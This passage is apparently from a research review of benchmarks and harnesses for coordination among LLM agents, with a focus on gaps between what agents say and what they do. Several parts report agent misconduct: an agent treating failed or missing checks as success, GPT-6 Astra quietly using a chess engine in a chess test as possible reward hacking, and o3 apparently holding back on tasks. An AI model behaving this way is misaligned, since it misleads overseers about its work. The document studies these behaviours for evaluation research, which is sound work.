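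Khatua and colleagues, who had tested human pairs by October, report that pairs of developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same restrictions, while agents solved 3 out of 10. Even if each group attempted only ten tasks, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Splitting the work and hiding the partner's code therefore probably didn't make the agents' failures inevitable.

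The human pairs' success on 9 out of 10 tasks doesn't establish the original claim about human productivity. Showing that people gain from having a teammate would require comparing the pairs with developers who built both features alone. A lone developer might also solve 9 out of 10, in which case people would have no coordination gap on these tasks, but working together wouldn't raise their success rate either.

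## Other team tasks and records of failed runs

Researchers have also tested teams of agents on mazes, shared resources, communication networks and household chores, and many of these teams did badly too. A low score is evidence of a say-do gap only if an agent said something correct and then failed to act on it, but most of these studies measured only the results.

### Mazes that neither agent can see in full

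In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on text mazes, each a six-by-six grid with walls in about 30% of the cells. The researchers made two copies of each maze and hid about half of the cells in each copy, so that every cell was visible in at least one of them. Each agent got one copy and had to ask its partner whether a hidden cell was a path or a wall.

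The agents could exchange up to 50 messages. They moved one cell at a time, and a move took effect as soon as both agreed to it. They had no set format for describing the maze, so they had to work one out. GPT-4.1 then extracted the agreed route from the transcript, and the researchers checked it against the full maze.

For the solo baseline, one agent received both partial maps. Nearly every model did reliably worse with a copy of itself than alone, though Davidson and colleagues show the solo scores only as a graph. The table gives paired results for some of the models. Progress is (a − b) / a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

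| Two copies of | Mazes solved | Average progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 82% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 0.84 |
| o3 | 66% | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 0.48 |
| Grok 3 | 13% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1% | 0.39 |

In pairs, stronger models mostly did better than weaker ones, though Grok 3 did much worse than the smaller Grok 3 Mini. GPT-5 did almost as well with a copy of itself as alone, even in ten-by-ten mazes, but it lost 42% of its solo score in CooperBench. One possible reason is that agreeing to a move in the maze is the same as making it, while a coding agent has to carry out its agreements in files its partner can't see. But the coding tasks were also much harder for GPT-5, which solved the mazes perfectly on its own.

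The maze scores also can't show a say-do gap, because the agreement rule prevents an agent from agreeing to go right and then going down. An agent can still ignore what its partner has told it. In one transcript, a Claude Sonnet 4 agent walked into a wall and apologized for not checking the map information its partner had provided. The scores don't separate such cases from other failures.

Some of the drop may have come from the procedure. A solo agent proposed a complete route and could then review it, while a pair committed to each step immediately and lost if it stepped into a wall. Making the solo agent commit one step at a time would show how much of the drop was due to having a partner.

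### Why it helps to let the stronger model begin

When o3 opened the conversation with GPT-4.1 Mini, the pair solved 52% of the mazes. When GPT-4.1 Mini opened, they solved 31%.

In the examples that Davidson and colleagues print, o3 opened by writing out its map row by row, explaining how it numbered the cells and asking about the ones it couldn't see, while GPT-4.1 Mini described only the cells next to the start. The second speaker tended to copy the first. GPT-4.1 Mini adopted o3's coordinates when o3 went first, but when GPT-4.1 Mini went first, o3 didn't share its whole map and planned only a step or so ahead.

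Agents need to agree on how they write coordinates because a true statement can mislead a partner who reads it differently. In one exchange between two Grok 3 agents, the first gave the row before the column and the second gave the column before the row. Neither noticed the mismatch because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order. They rejected an open cell and chose a wall. The agents acted on what they had said, so communication failed without a say-do gap.

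To test whether the opening was responsible, the researchers had o3 write only the first message, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. That one message substantially improved the result. It couldn't have given away the solution, because o3 had seen only half of the map. The longer the weak models had been talking before o3 joined, the less it helped.

### When every agent acts at once

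Agents can also fail when each makes a reasonable move but they all make it at the same moment. Computer scientists illustrate this with the Dining Philosophers, a problem that Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

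In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave the problem to groups of five agents running the same model. In each of up to 30 steps, an agent could take its left fork, take its right fork, put down what it held or wait. The table shows the results when all five acted at once and couldn't communicate.

| Player | Runs with a deadlock | Meals per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.446 |
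| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.146 |
| Random moves | 13% | 0.303 |

Every model deadlocked more often than a program that moved at random, although GPT-5.2's rate was too close to the random program's to distinguish with 20 to 30 runs each. Five copies of one model with nearly identical prompts are likely to choose the same move, which causes deadlock in this game, while random players avoid it when their moves happen to differ.

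However, the deadlock rate overstates how badly the models did. It counts a run as a failure if at any step every fork is taken and nobody holds two, even though the agents could still put their forks down. It also counts runs that ran out of time as failures. Three of the five models produced more meals than random play.

Agents that can't communicate make no promises, so these runs contain no gap between what agents say and what they do. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then let Gemini 2.5 Flash agents exchange messages before each action. The agents still deadlocked in 87% of runs with one round of messages, but in none of 20 runs with three rounds. In a single round, all the agents announce their plans at once and can't reply to one another, so they can all see a conflict and still not resolve it.

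In the three-round runs, the agents' stated intentions matched their moves 76.2% of the time. The groups avoided deadlock even though nearly a quarter of the statements didn't match, so a gap between what agents say and do doesn't always make a team fail. Some of the mismatches may not have been broken promises. If the figure includes messages from the early rounds, an agent that openly changed its plan in the third round would count as inconsistent.

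Changing the instructions worked as well as adding messages. One version told even-numbered agents to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to reach for the left, which eliminated deadlocks and produced 0.733 meals per step. Another told the agents to think about what the others would do, and deadlocks fell from 90% to 5%. GPT-4 also improved in the Battle of the Sexes when it had to predict its partner's move first. A third version, which told agents to vary when they reached for a fork, eliminated deadlocks too but produced only 0.275 meals per step, because agents don't eat while they hold back.

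Hasan and BusiReddyGari's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. They tested the messages and instructions only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same default protocol, deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the model. Having the agents act one at a time eliminated deadlocks for Gemini but not for Claude Opus 4.5, which failed in 60% of those runs, largely because its agents kept waiting until time ran out.

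Doubling the group from five agents to ten cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10%. But a deadlock among ten agents requires all ten to be stuck at the same time, so the lower rate doesn't show that larger teams coordinate better.

### Agents that can talk only to their neighbors

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that places 4, 8 or 16 agents in a network where each can message only its neighbors. After a fixed number of rounds, every agent gives a final answer, and the group passes only if all the answers fit together. The table shows the range of scores for ten models.

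| Task | What the group must achieve | Share solved, worst to best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus | Everyone picks the same value, 0 or 1 | 67–100% |
| Leader election | Exactly one agent says it is the leader | 19–100% |
| Matching | Neighbors pair off until no more pairs are possible | 12–75% |
| Vertex cover | Every link has a coordinator at one end, with no unnecessary coordinators | 7–73% |
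| Coloring | No two neighbors choose the same group | 5–62% |

Consensus is the easiest task for copies of one model, because agents that all choose 0 by habit pass without coordinating. Making the same choice guarantees failure in graph coloring and in the dining philosophers problem.

Timing matters in these networks because a message crosses only one link per round. For leader election, the researchers allow 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the number of links between the two agents farthest apart, so a network with a D of 3 gets seven rounds. If an agent proposes in round 1 that whoever comes first alphabetically should lead, the proposal can reach everyone by round 3. If it waits until round 6, agents three links away will never receive the proposal and may be following another rule. An agent that adopts a rule without telling its neighbors creates the same problem, even if it decides early.

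A group can fail without anyone breaking a promise. If two neighbors both choose group 2, one of them may have promised to choose group 3, or they may never have discussed it. The score is the same in both cases because it depends only on the final answers.

Grötschla and colleagues report that strong models did well in small networks and worse as the networks grew. Some decline is inevitable because a single conflict makes the whole group fail. If each link in a 30-link network independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance of all 30 being right would be only 21%.

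### Household chores with one planner or several

*CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 897 tasks in a simulated home, where agents have to divide chores, do steps in the right order, share a single knife, or pass objects through an intermediate spot. Averaged over 11 models, the success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. Two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, seem to handle larger teams well, since their success rates stayed comparatively stable. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open-weight model, fell from 16.9% with two agents to 7.7% with four.

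But these figures seem to come from runs in which one model controlled the whole team. In the benchmark's main test, a central planner receives every agent's camera view and chooses all the actions. The average success rate in that test is 46.6%, which matches the average of the three team-size figures weighted by number of tasks. The stability of the two strong models therefore shows that one planner can direct four bodies, which is different from four agents coordinating with one another.

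Chen and colleagues did test separate planners, using four models and 240 of the tasks.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| One planner for the whole team | 48.0% |
| A planner for each agent, with messages | 39.6% |
| A planner for each agent, without messages | 36.7% |

Messages recovered only about a quarter of what the teams lost by planning separately. Each agent wrote its message while choosing its action, and its teammates saw the message in the next round. A message like "I'm taking the knife" arrived too late to stop a teammate from reaching for the knife in the same round.

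In the notes, agents told teammates what they were doing or would do, so researchers could compare the notes with each sender's next actions. CoCoBench's scores use only the actions, so they don't measure whether agents did what they said they would.

Even with a central planner, stronger models weren't better at every task. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 95% of the tasks that depended on order but only 38% of those that required dividing independent chores. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, completed 95% of the chore-dividing tasks. Broken rules don't explain most of Claude's failures, since its plans were legal in 96.3% of all runs. It may have stopped too early or run out of steps.

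### Working at once or in turn on shared code

Mediratta and colleagues provide better evidence on whether the gap shrinks in newer models, because they tested separate agents and recorded their messages. They used dependent requests, where one agent's code has to work with the other's, as well as the conflicting requests described earlier. They also tested three open-weight models, each in two harnesses. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed, with the open-weight results averaged.

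| Arrangement | Claude Opus 4.8, conflicting | Claude Opus 4.8, dependent | Open-weight, conflicting | Open-weight, dependent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Two in turn | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |

The open-weight models also attempted 70 additional tasks, which were harder on average. On the conflicting tasks that all the models attempted, the open-weight models averaged 72% alone and 22% in unaware pairs, both slightly higher than Claude's scores. The gap between working alone and working in pairs was large for every model, and Claude showed no sign of coordinating better than the others.

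One task involved a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a variable name is valid. The first request was to make the rules stricter, and the second was to add an option to accept names with dots, such as "foo.bar". When two Claude agents worked at the same time without knowing about each other, one rewrote the body of the function and the other added the option to the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but no merged version passed both sets. When the agents worked in turn, the second built on the first one's code and passed.

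Poor coding doesn't explain most of the gap. Working alone, with the tests to check its work against, Claude passed 98% of the conflicting tasks. Pairs passed only 38%, even though each agent had the tests for its own request. The paired agents didn't know about each other, so broken promises can't have caused the gap either.

Seeing a history of the partner's edits didn't make taking turns more effective. Claude's success rate went from 54% to 50% on conflicting tasks and stayed at 77% on dependent ones. It's surprising that success didn't fall further, because agents that saw the history overwrote their partner's work more often, and the first agent's request passed in only 37% of runs with an overwrite, compared with 73% of runs without one. But the researchers counted an overwrite whenever an agent removed at least half of the lines its partner had just added, and an agent can do that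 without changing what the code does.

In 74% of conversations about dependent tasks, the agents agreed on specific names, inputs or ownership. Yet in 53% of the failures on these tasks, the code merged cleanly and then broke because the two halves used different names, inputs or data formats. Some of these agents may have departed from an agreement, but the 53% includes pairs that couldn't communicate, so we can't tell from it how many did.

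### Classifying failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collects failed runs from many systems and sorts them by cause. Mediratta and colleagues summarize the result as 14 kinds of failure in three areas: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking whether the task was done. A say-do gap would most naturally fall under misalignment or, if an agent reports work it hasn't done, under checking. The total number of failures is a poor measure of the gap, because a system can fail through its design even if every agent keeps its word.

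The value of such labels depends on whether different readers would assign the same ones. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the maze study, Davidson and colleagues had two models label the agents' disagreements. Kappa was 0.70 for disputes about facts, such as whether a cell was a wall, but only 0.48 for disputes about strategy or about what the agents meant. Deciding whether an agent ignored a message or misunderstood it requires the second kind of judgment.

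Mediratta and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by testing each agent's code both on its own and after merging. This let them distinguish bad code from bad coordination without guessing at motives, but identifying a broken promise still requires comparing what each agent said with the edits it made afterward.

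## What happens when plans are spelled out and promises can be checked

A harness can compare what agents promised with what they are doing while they work. Several research groups built such harnesses in 2026, and their experiments also help explain why agents fail. If the say-do gap closes when researchers change only the harness, the model already had the ability and something else was missing. Small interventions of this kind include having GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, and the explicit policy and the bonus in the company experiment.

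A harness can supply missing information or make agents keep their promises, but it can also do the coordinating for them. How much we can learn about the model from an improvement therefore depends on which decisions the harness leaves to it.

### A leader, a task list and shared notes

In May 2026, CooperBench published GPT-5.5 runs comparing two ways of organizing a pair of agents. In the peer setup, each agent built one feature and could pull its partner's code through Git. In the team setup, the agents shared a task list and a scratchpad for notes, and one agent, the lead, combined both features into one program and reran the tests. Teams did better than a single agent, but peers did worse, passing 51% of tasks compared with the single agent's 56%.

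CooperBench then removed parts of the team setup one at a time on a sample of 50 tasks, a few of which produced no result.

| Part removed | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 31 of 50 |
| Shared scratchpad | 15 of 46 |
| Shared task list | 20 of 48 |
| Coordination protocol | 35 of 50 |

The drop without the scratchpad is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The protocol did not help, and while using it the lead spent time reminding its partner to mark items as done.

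The peers' main disadvantage may have been that nobody was assigned to combine their code. If their versions conflicted, the benchmark tested only the first agent's code. In 32% of pairs, both agents submitted identical code, which CooperBench explains as two agents copying each other until one feature was lost. That can't be what usually happened. Only 13% of pairs merged cleanly, yet 51% passed, so in many pairs an agent must have had both features in its own copy.

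### Rules that agents write and the harness applies

*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which agents write their own working rules. When a problem keeps recurring, an agent can propose a rule that states when it applies, who is responsible and what evidence they must provide. If the rule passes validation and the members approve it, the harness turns it into code that affects later work. In one run, agents proposed that anyone changing a shared interface should check it against the written specification and show current test results. The harness applied this rule 211 times to 12 pull requests (requests to merge code), 11 of which were eventually merged.

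For CooperBench, Du and colleagues used a version with two peers and no leader:

1. Each agent receives the description of its own feature and a private copy of the code.
2. The agents share requirements and findings through messages or shared documents.
3. Each agent edits and tests its code, then opens a pull request for its partner to review.
4. The harness replays the integration, and both agents update to the shared version.
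5. Both agents confirm that they have the same final version, and the benchmark tests it.

The model writes the code and the messages, but a scoring formula chooses whether an agent codes, sends a message or reviews next.

| Percentage of pairs passed | Relic | Peers | One agent | Lead and member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 469 pairs, after exclusions | 79.1 | 59.1 | 66.3 | 74.4 |
| 616 pairs, no exclusions for faulty tests | 63.0 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

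Du and colleagues emphasize Relic's 20-point lead over the strongest peer setup that CooperBench had released. But Relic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other systems ran on GPT-5.5, so some of the lead may come from the difference in models.

The exclusions also favored Relic. Du and colleagues removed 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs because they judged the tests unfair. In one task, for example, the option was "compress" in the description but "compression" in the hidden test. Removing such tasks is reasonable, but the audit ran alongside Relic's runs. The excluded pairs included 52 that the GPT-5.5 peers had passed and only 21 that Relic had passed. On all 652 pairs, Relic led the peers by 11.5 points, and the team with a leader did slightly better than Relic.

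A smaller comparison used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. Of 47 pairs, one agent working alone solved 26, the official peer setup solved 13 and Relic solved 28. The rise from 13 to 28 is unlikely to be due to chance, so Opus had the coding ability these tasks needed but failed to use it in the official peer setup. The cause of the improvement is less clear because Relic changed many things at once, including who merged the code. The rules may have contributed little.

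Relic's 28 of 47 pairs, against 26 for an agent working alone, does not show an advantage, because a two-pair difference could easily reverse in another run. The lone agent also worked without Relic's checks, which can help even an agent without a partner. Du and colleagues added a fixed set of similar rules to a single agent on 25 tasks from another benchmark, ProgramBench, and its average score rose from 64.2% to 70.9%. The harness blocked the agent 40 times, either because it had changed the code without testing it again or had treated a failed or missing check as a success.

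None of these scores can be compared directly with the roughly 25% that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs achieved in the original benchmark. Khatua and colleagues tested older models and merged the agents' code automatically, while Relic's agents merge their code themselves before delivering the program. The 79.1% score also excludes more than a quarter of the tasks.

Du and colleagues also tested whether written rules work without enforcement. In longer projects with teams of eight Opus agents, they left the rules readable but stopped the harness from applying them. The share of requirements that the teams fully met fell from 22.2% to 15.0%. The models weren't free to follow everything they had written, because the formula that chooses routine actions takes account of enforced rules but not of rules in prose. The drop therefore may not reflect a say-do gap, in which agents write a rule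 and then don't follow it.

### Checking code against an agreement

*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces free-form messages between agents with records that the harness can act on. A leader divides a program among three workers, who communicate only through these records. Before writing shared code, a worker records the code's interface, including the names, inputs and outputs that others can rely on. The harness creates a placeholder with that interface so the others can start building on it.

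When the worker submits the finished code, the harness compares it with the record without running the code. It rejects the code only if it can prove a mismatch, for example if the record specifies an attribute called "errors" but the code creates "_problems". A worker can revise the agreement, but everyone who depends on the changed part must then read the new version before they can finish. Workers also record useful findings, which the harness shows to others when they open the relevant code.

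With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness rejected 16% of submissions. This is a rare direct measurement of how often agents' code departs from a recorded commitment, although some rejections were probably slips or leftover placeholders.

The check covers the form of the code but not its behavior, so it would have missed some of the failures in CooperBench. It compares the names and order of inputs but not their default values, so the Jinja agents could have passed with opposite defaults for "case_sensitive". In the bypass case, it could have caught a missing "bypass" method but not a missing check inside "get".

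Xue and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks in which agents build whole programs from a description. On average, AECP teams passed 52% of the hidden tests, a single agent passed 47%, and teams with free-form messages passed about 41%. They report these as relative gains of 10.6% over a single agent and 28.2% over free-form teams. Both kinds of team had the same plan and division of work, so comparing them is a fair test of the protocol as a whole.

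The advantage over a single agent is less impressive, because AECP used 46% more tokens. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better alone. When Xue and colleagues let the leader choose the team size, it assigned just one worker to 39 of the 104 tasks. The average score stayed the same, and the work took 19% less time.

It is also unclear which part of AECP raised the scores, because Xue and colleagues measured how each addition changed token use but not test results. A team whose members worked separately used 12.3 million tokens. Adding a shared workspace with recorded findings reduced this to 9.2 million, and then adding the interface agreements reduced it to 8.0 million.

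### Messages that are themselves plans

In a Minecraft experiment from *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), one agent knows which item a customer has ordered, and its partner knows which of them is supposed to craft it. The sender's message is a plan in a compact code that lists its own steps, such as handing over planks, and the steps it wants its partner to take afterward, such as making a table and putting it in a chest. If the two agents' plans fit together, a program records them as a commitment, carries out the steps and checks the inventories to confirm the handoff.

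With the same DeepSeek model, agents completed all 768 trials using plans and 766 of 768 using ordinary dialogue. Plans saved time and money because dialogue required 2.8 times as much output, but they could barely improve the completion rate.

The experiment does show that a trial can fail even when every promise is kept. When the agents had to work out assignments from written descriptions, 2,198 trials failed after the agents had formed a commitment. In 2,181 of them, both sides of the commitment were fulfilled, but it had assigned the agents the wrong work. An evaluator who checked only whether promises were kept would have missed 99% of these failures. The result is weak evidence about whether the models are reliable partners, because ordinary code carried out the steps.

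### Making cooperation pay

The agents in these teams shared a goal. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, studied what sustains cooperation when interests conflict. Six models played four social dilemmas with instructions to maximize their own points. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the partner gets nothing. The researchers compared four mechanisms:

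- Repetition: The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. Against a partner that never forgives a defection, a player who always cooperates earns 10 points on average, and one who always defects earns 7.
- Reputation: Players change partners every round and see the new partner's record.
- Mediation: Players can delegate their move to a program with published rules. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.
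- Contracts: Players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector has to pay the partner 2 points, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does.

In the table, 0 is what players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After successful models spread |
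| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, plus the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, almost always defected. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which mechanism will work best. Contracts and mediation may have an advantage because they settle the terms in advance, while repetition and reputation require each player to judge how others will react.

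The models wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules, then voted on which proposal to use. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as any other move, whatever the other players did. The models therefore understood how to make cooperation worthwhile, and they cooperated once it was. This result fits the explanation that agents fail to cooperate because they pursue a competing objective. It isn't evidence of a say-do gap, because the agents had promised nothing and were following their instructions when they defected.

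### New partners and training

Cooperation that depends on a familiar partner may stop when the partner changes. In the CoopEval games, the average payoff fell from 0.59 when players kept the same partner to 0.32 when they changed partners and could see partners' records. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record.

Relic's rules carried over better. Du and colleagues gave finished rules to new agents who were working on a new product and could not see the history behind the rules. Teams of GPT-5.6 Terra agents passed 25.4% of the test cases without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them and 41.2% when the harness also enforced them. Reading the rules seems to have helped at least as much as enforcing them, but the gain from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.6 points.

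Developers could instead train the model to cooperate, so that cooperation would not depend on the harness. Tewolde and colleagues mention 2025 studies by Tennant and colleagues and by Piche and colleagues, in which researchers fine-tuned models for this purpose. They warn that such training protects a group only if every developer adopts it, and that further training to win one-off dilemmas tends to push agents back toward defection.

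Zhu and colleagues trained a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) to write plans for the Minecraft tasks. On kinds of task left out of training, it succeeded in 98.1% of trials when each commitment covered several steps and in 91.3% when each covered one. Both partners had learned the same compact code, so these trials didn't test whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar partners. Researchers could test that by pairing the trained agents with models from other developers or with people.

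### Does the harness replace cooperation?

Evidence from *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, July 2026) supports the objection that a team whose harness prevents conflicts hasn't shown that it can cooperate. The paper describes a program that requires each agent to declare which parts of the code it will change before it starts. If two declarations overlap, one agent waits for the other to finish and then builds on its work. In a trial on six CooperBench pairs, all six passed, compared with four when the agents always took turns.

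Nikolaev (2026) reported the main evaluation in August, in a second paper also titled *Claim Plane*. The evaluation ran each of 30 feature pairs three times, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the coder.

| Arrangement | Runs in which agents took turns | Runs passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both agents at once, no declarations | 0% | 23.3% |
| Declarations, strict version | 96.7% | 50.0% |
| Declarations, flexible version | 40.0% | 22.2% |
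| Always in turn | 100% | 50.0% |

The strict version more than doubled the success rate by making the agents take turns in nearly every run. It did no better than a harness that always makes them take turns, and the advantage from the six-pair trial disappeared. The harness had removed almost every situation in which the agents needed to cooperate well, so they didn't become better at cooperating.

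The flexible version let more agents work at the same time and stopped any agent that tried to edit code outside its declaration. These stops ended 46 of the 90 runs. In 45 of them, the agent was working in the wrong part of a file that the declaration mentioned. A different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had written the declarations, so these cases should not count as broken promises.

An agent also can't easily know, before writing the code, which lines it will need to change. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) describes an attempt to divide 14 closely connected pairs of features in advance, but 12 of the merges still conflicted. An agent may sincerely promise to edit only lines 40 to 60, then discover that its feature needs a change on line 75.

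Another method leaves more of the work to the agents. In the same project, CooperBench had the first agent leave a test of its feature, and the second agent had to keep that test passing while adding its own feature. The test works like a promise that the second agent can check by running it. On the 14 connected pairs, successes rose from 5 to 8, and in all three new successes the second agent had stopped breaking the first one's feature. But the researchers chose this method after studying failures on the same pairs, and they ran each version only once, so some of the new successes might have happened anyway. On each of two other sets of tasks, one fewer pair succeeded with this method.

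The objection is weaker here, because the harness doesn't tell the second agent how to fit the two features together. It is also weaker for AECP, where the harness reports a mismatch but the worker has to repair it. The objection is weakest where nothing is enforced. For example, Mediratta and colleagues' pairs of Claude agents did much better once each agent was given its partner's request and told to solve both. Those agents still had to agree on a design and carry it out, so a large part of what they had lacked was information and a clear joint task.

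People also rely on contracts and code review, and a team that needs them can still be cooperating. According to Stanford HAI, the CooperBench researchers suggested that agents could sign contract-like agreements and that developers could verify whether agents had kept them. Researchers could test how much such a system depends on enforcement by having the harness record violations without blocking them. If agents broke their agreements no more often than when violations were blocked, enforcement would have contributed little to their compliance.

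## How much weight evaluators should give to words and to actions

It is much easier to ask an agent about cooperation than to watch it cooperate. A researcher can put hundreds of questions to a model in an afternoon, while a test of behavior needs partners, shared work and a way to score the result. Evaluators would save a lot of effort if good answers were a reliable sign of good behavior, but Riemer and colleagues argue that nobody can take this for granted with language models. Applied to cooperation, their argument runs:

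1. A verbal test measures whether an agent can state the right move or predict its partner's.
2. The score predicts behavior only if the agent applies what it states.
3. Language models often don't apply what they state.
4. A verbal score alone therefore doesn't justify a claim about how an agent will behave.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is nearly a definition, but a verbal score depends on the question format as well as the model. Mixtral, for example, predicted its partner's moves far better in one format than in another.

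The second premise is too strong. Two abilities can improve together even if neither depends on the other. If models that predicted well also tended to play well, an evaluator could use the easier verbal test as a rough guide to how models play. The evaluator would first have to check that the two go together, and Riemer and colleagues' results are discouraging. They tested Llama-2 in three sizes, each in a base version and a chat version. At every size, the chat version predicted its partner less accurately (92–94% of moves, against 96–97%) but had lower regret (0.86–0.90 a round, against 0.97–1.02). The differences in regret are small compared with the margins of error, so the results don't prove that the verbal test ranks models backward, but they don't support using it in place of watching models play.

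The third premise is true of only some models. Gemma 2 27B usually pressed the wrong button after reasoning correctly, while Claude Haiku 4.5's poker action almost always matched its stated decision. The conclusion still holds, because an evaluator usually can't tell in advance which kind of model they have.

Examiners often assume that people who say the right thing will also do it. Research on exercise intentions shows that this assumption sometimes fails, but people who can explain a simple rule can usually follow it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a failure that Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) called "Potemkin understanding", in which a model correctly defines a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, but misapplies it in ways that no person who could define it would. Asking for a definition is therefore a poor way to test whether such a model can apply a concept, though it is a reasonable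 shortcut with people.

### What words add

Words are still useful to evaluators because actions can be just as hard to interpret. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) describes a chess test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra read in its prompt that the test would measure "your ability to play chess", and it had access to a chess engine. It used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output. Astra may have been cheating, or it may have counted the engine as part of its ability, since OpenAI trained it to use tools. When Hoang added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five games.

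The first 20 games fit both readings. The change of wording favors the innocent one but doesn't settle the question, because a model that knew it was cheating might also stop once the prompt spelled out the rule. An evaluator could learn more by asking Astra before the game what it thought the rules allowed. If it answered that engines were forbidden and then used one, a misunderstanding would be a much less plausible explanation.

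Low scores can also have different causes. In the company experiment, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both completed less than a third of the tasks they could have. An evaluator could not tell from these results alone that o3 was writing about bargaining chips while Flash was struggling with its requests. The automated exchanges also suggested this difference, but o3's private thoughts suggested a motive.

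Success can also be misleading. Copies of one model can reach a consensus because they all choose 0 by habit, and the reasoning model that beat a repetitive partner may have just repeated its last winning move. If an agent explains its move correctly beforehand, it is less likely to have succeeded by luck, especially if the explanation still fits after the evaluator changes the game.

An agent's words may even contain information about it that an observer can't get by watching it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Binder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behavior. But the evidence is mixed. Song and colleagues (2025) found that models' judgments about grammar tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked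 other models' probabilities.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how a person uses it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the language. Firestone (2020) argues that comparisons between people and machines should make the same distinction.

Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a base language model may fail because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to different continuations show that it can tell the right answer from the wrong one. Studies that compare people with models also often test them under unequal conditions, since people may get instructions and practice trials while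 models get neither.

Answering a question about cooperation is a performance, just as making a move is. A good answer shows that the model can describe cooperation well when a prompt asks it to, which may be a different ability from choosing a good move. If an agent answers well but moves badly, its answers therefore don't establish that it knows how to cooperate and only fails to act on that knowledge.

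In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. A boy who reliably makes legal chess moves knows how to play even if he can't state the rules, while a boy who can recite the rules but can't make legal moves does not. Ryle rejected the idea that intelligent action always consists of consulting a rule and then applying it. People can apply a rule well or badly. If applying it well meant consulting a second rule, they would have to apply that one well too, which would require a third, and they would never act.

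Something similar happened in the button experiment, where Gemma wrote out the rule correctly but still named the wrong button. Hints that an infinite score always wins, in effect a rule for applying the rule, made little difference. But the smaller Gemma models that learned to copy good choices played well without stating any rule.

Philosophers still dispute Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Stanley and Williamson (2001) hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, so someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a certain way of riding is a way for them to ride. But they add that the rider must grasp this fact in a practical way, and reciting the fact doesn't show that the rider grasps it that way. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to settle the dispute.

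The distinction between competence and performance can be used to excuse any failure. If an agent overwrites its partner's code, someone can always blame the prompt, the tools or the memory limit. An evaluation would be a poor test of an ability if no result could count as evidence against that ability.

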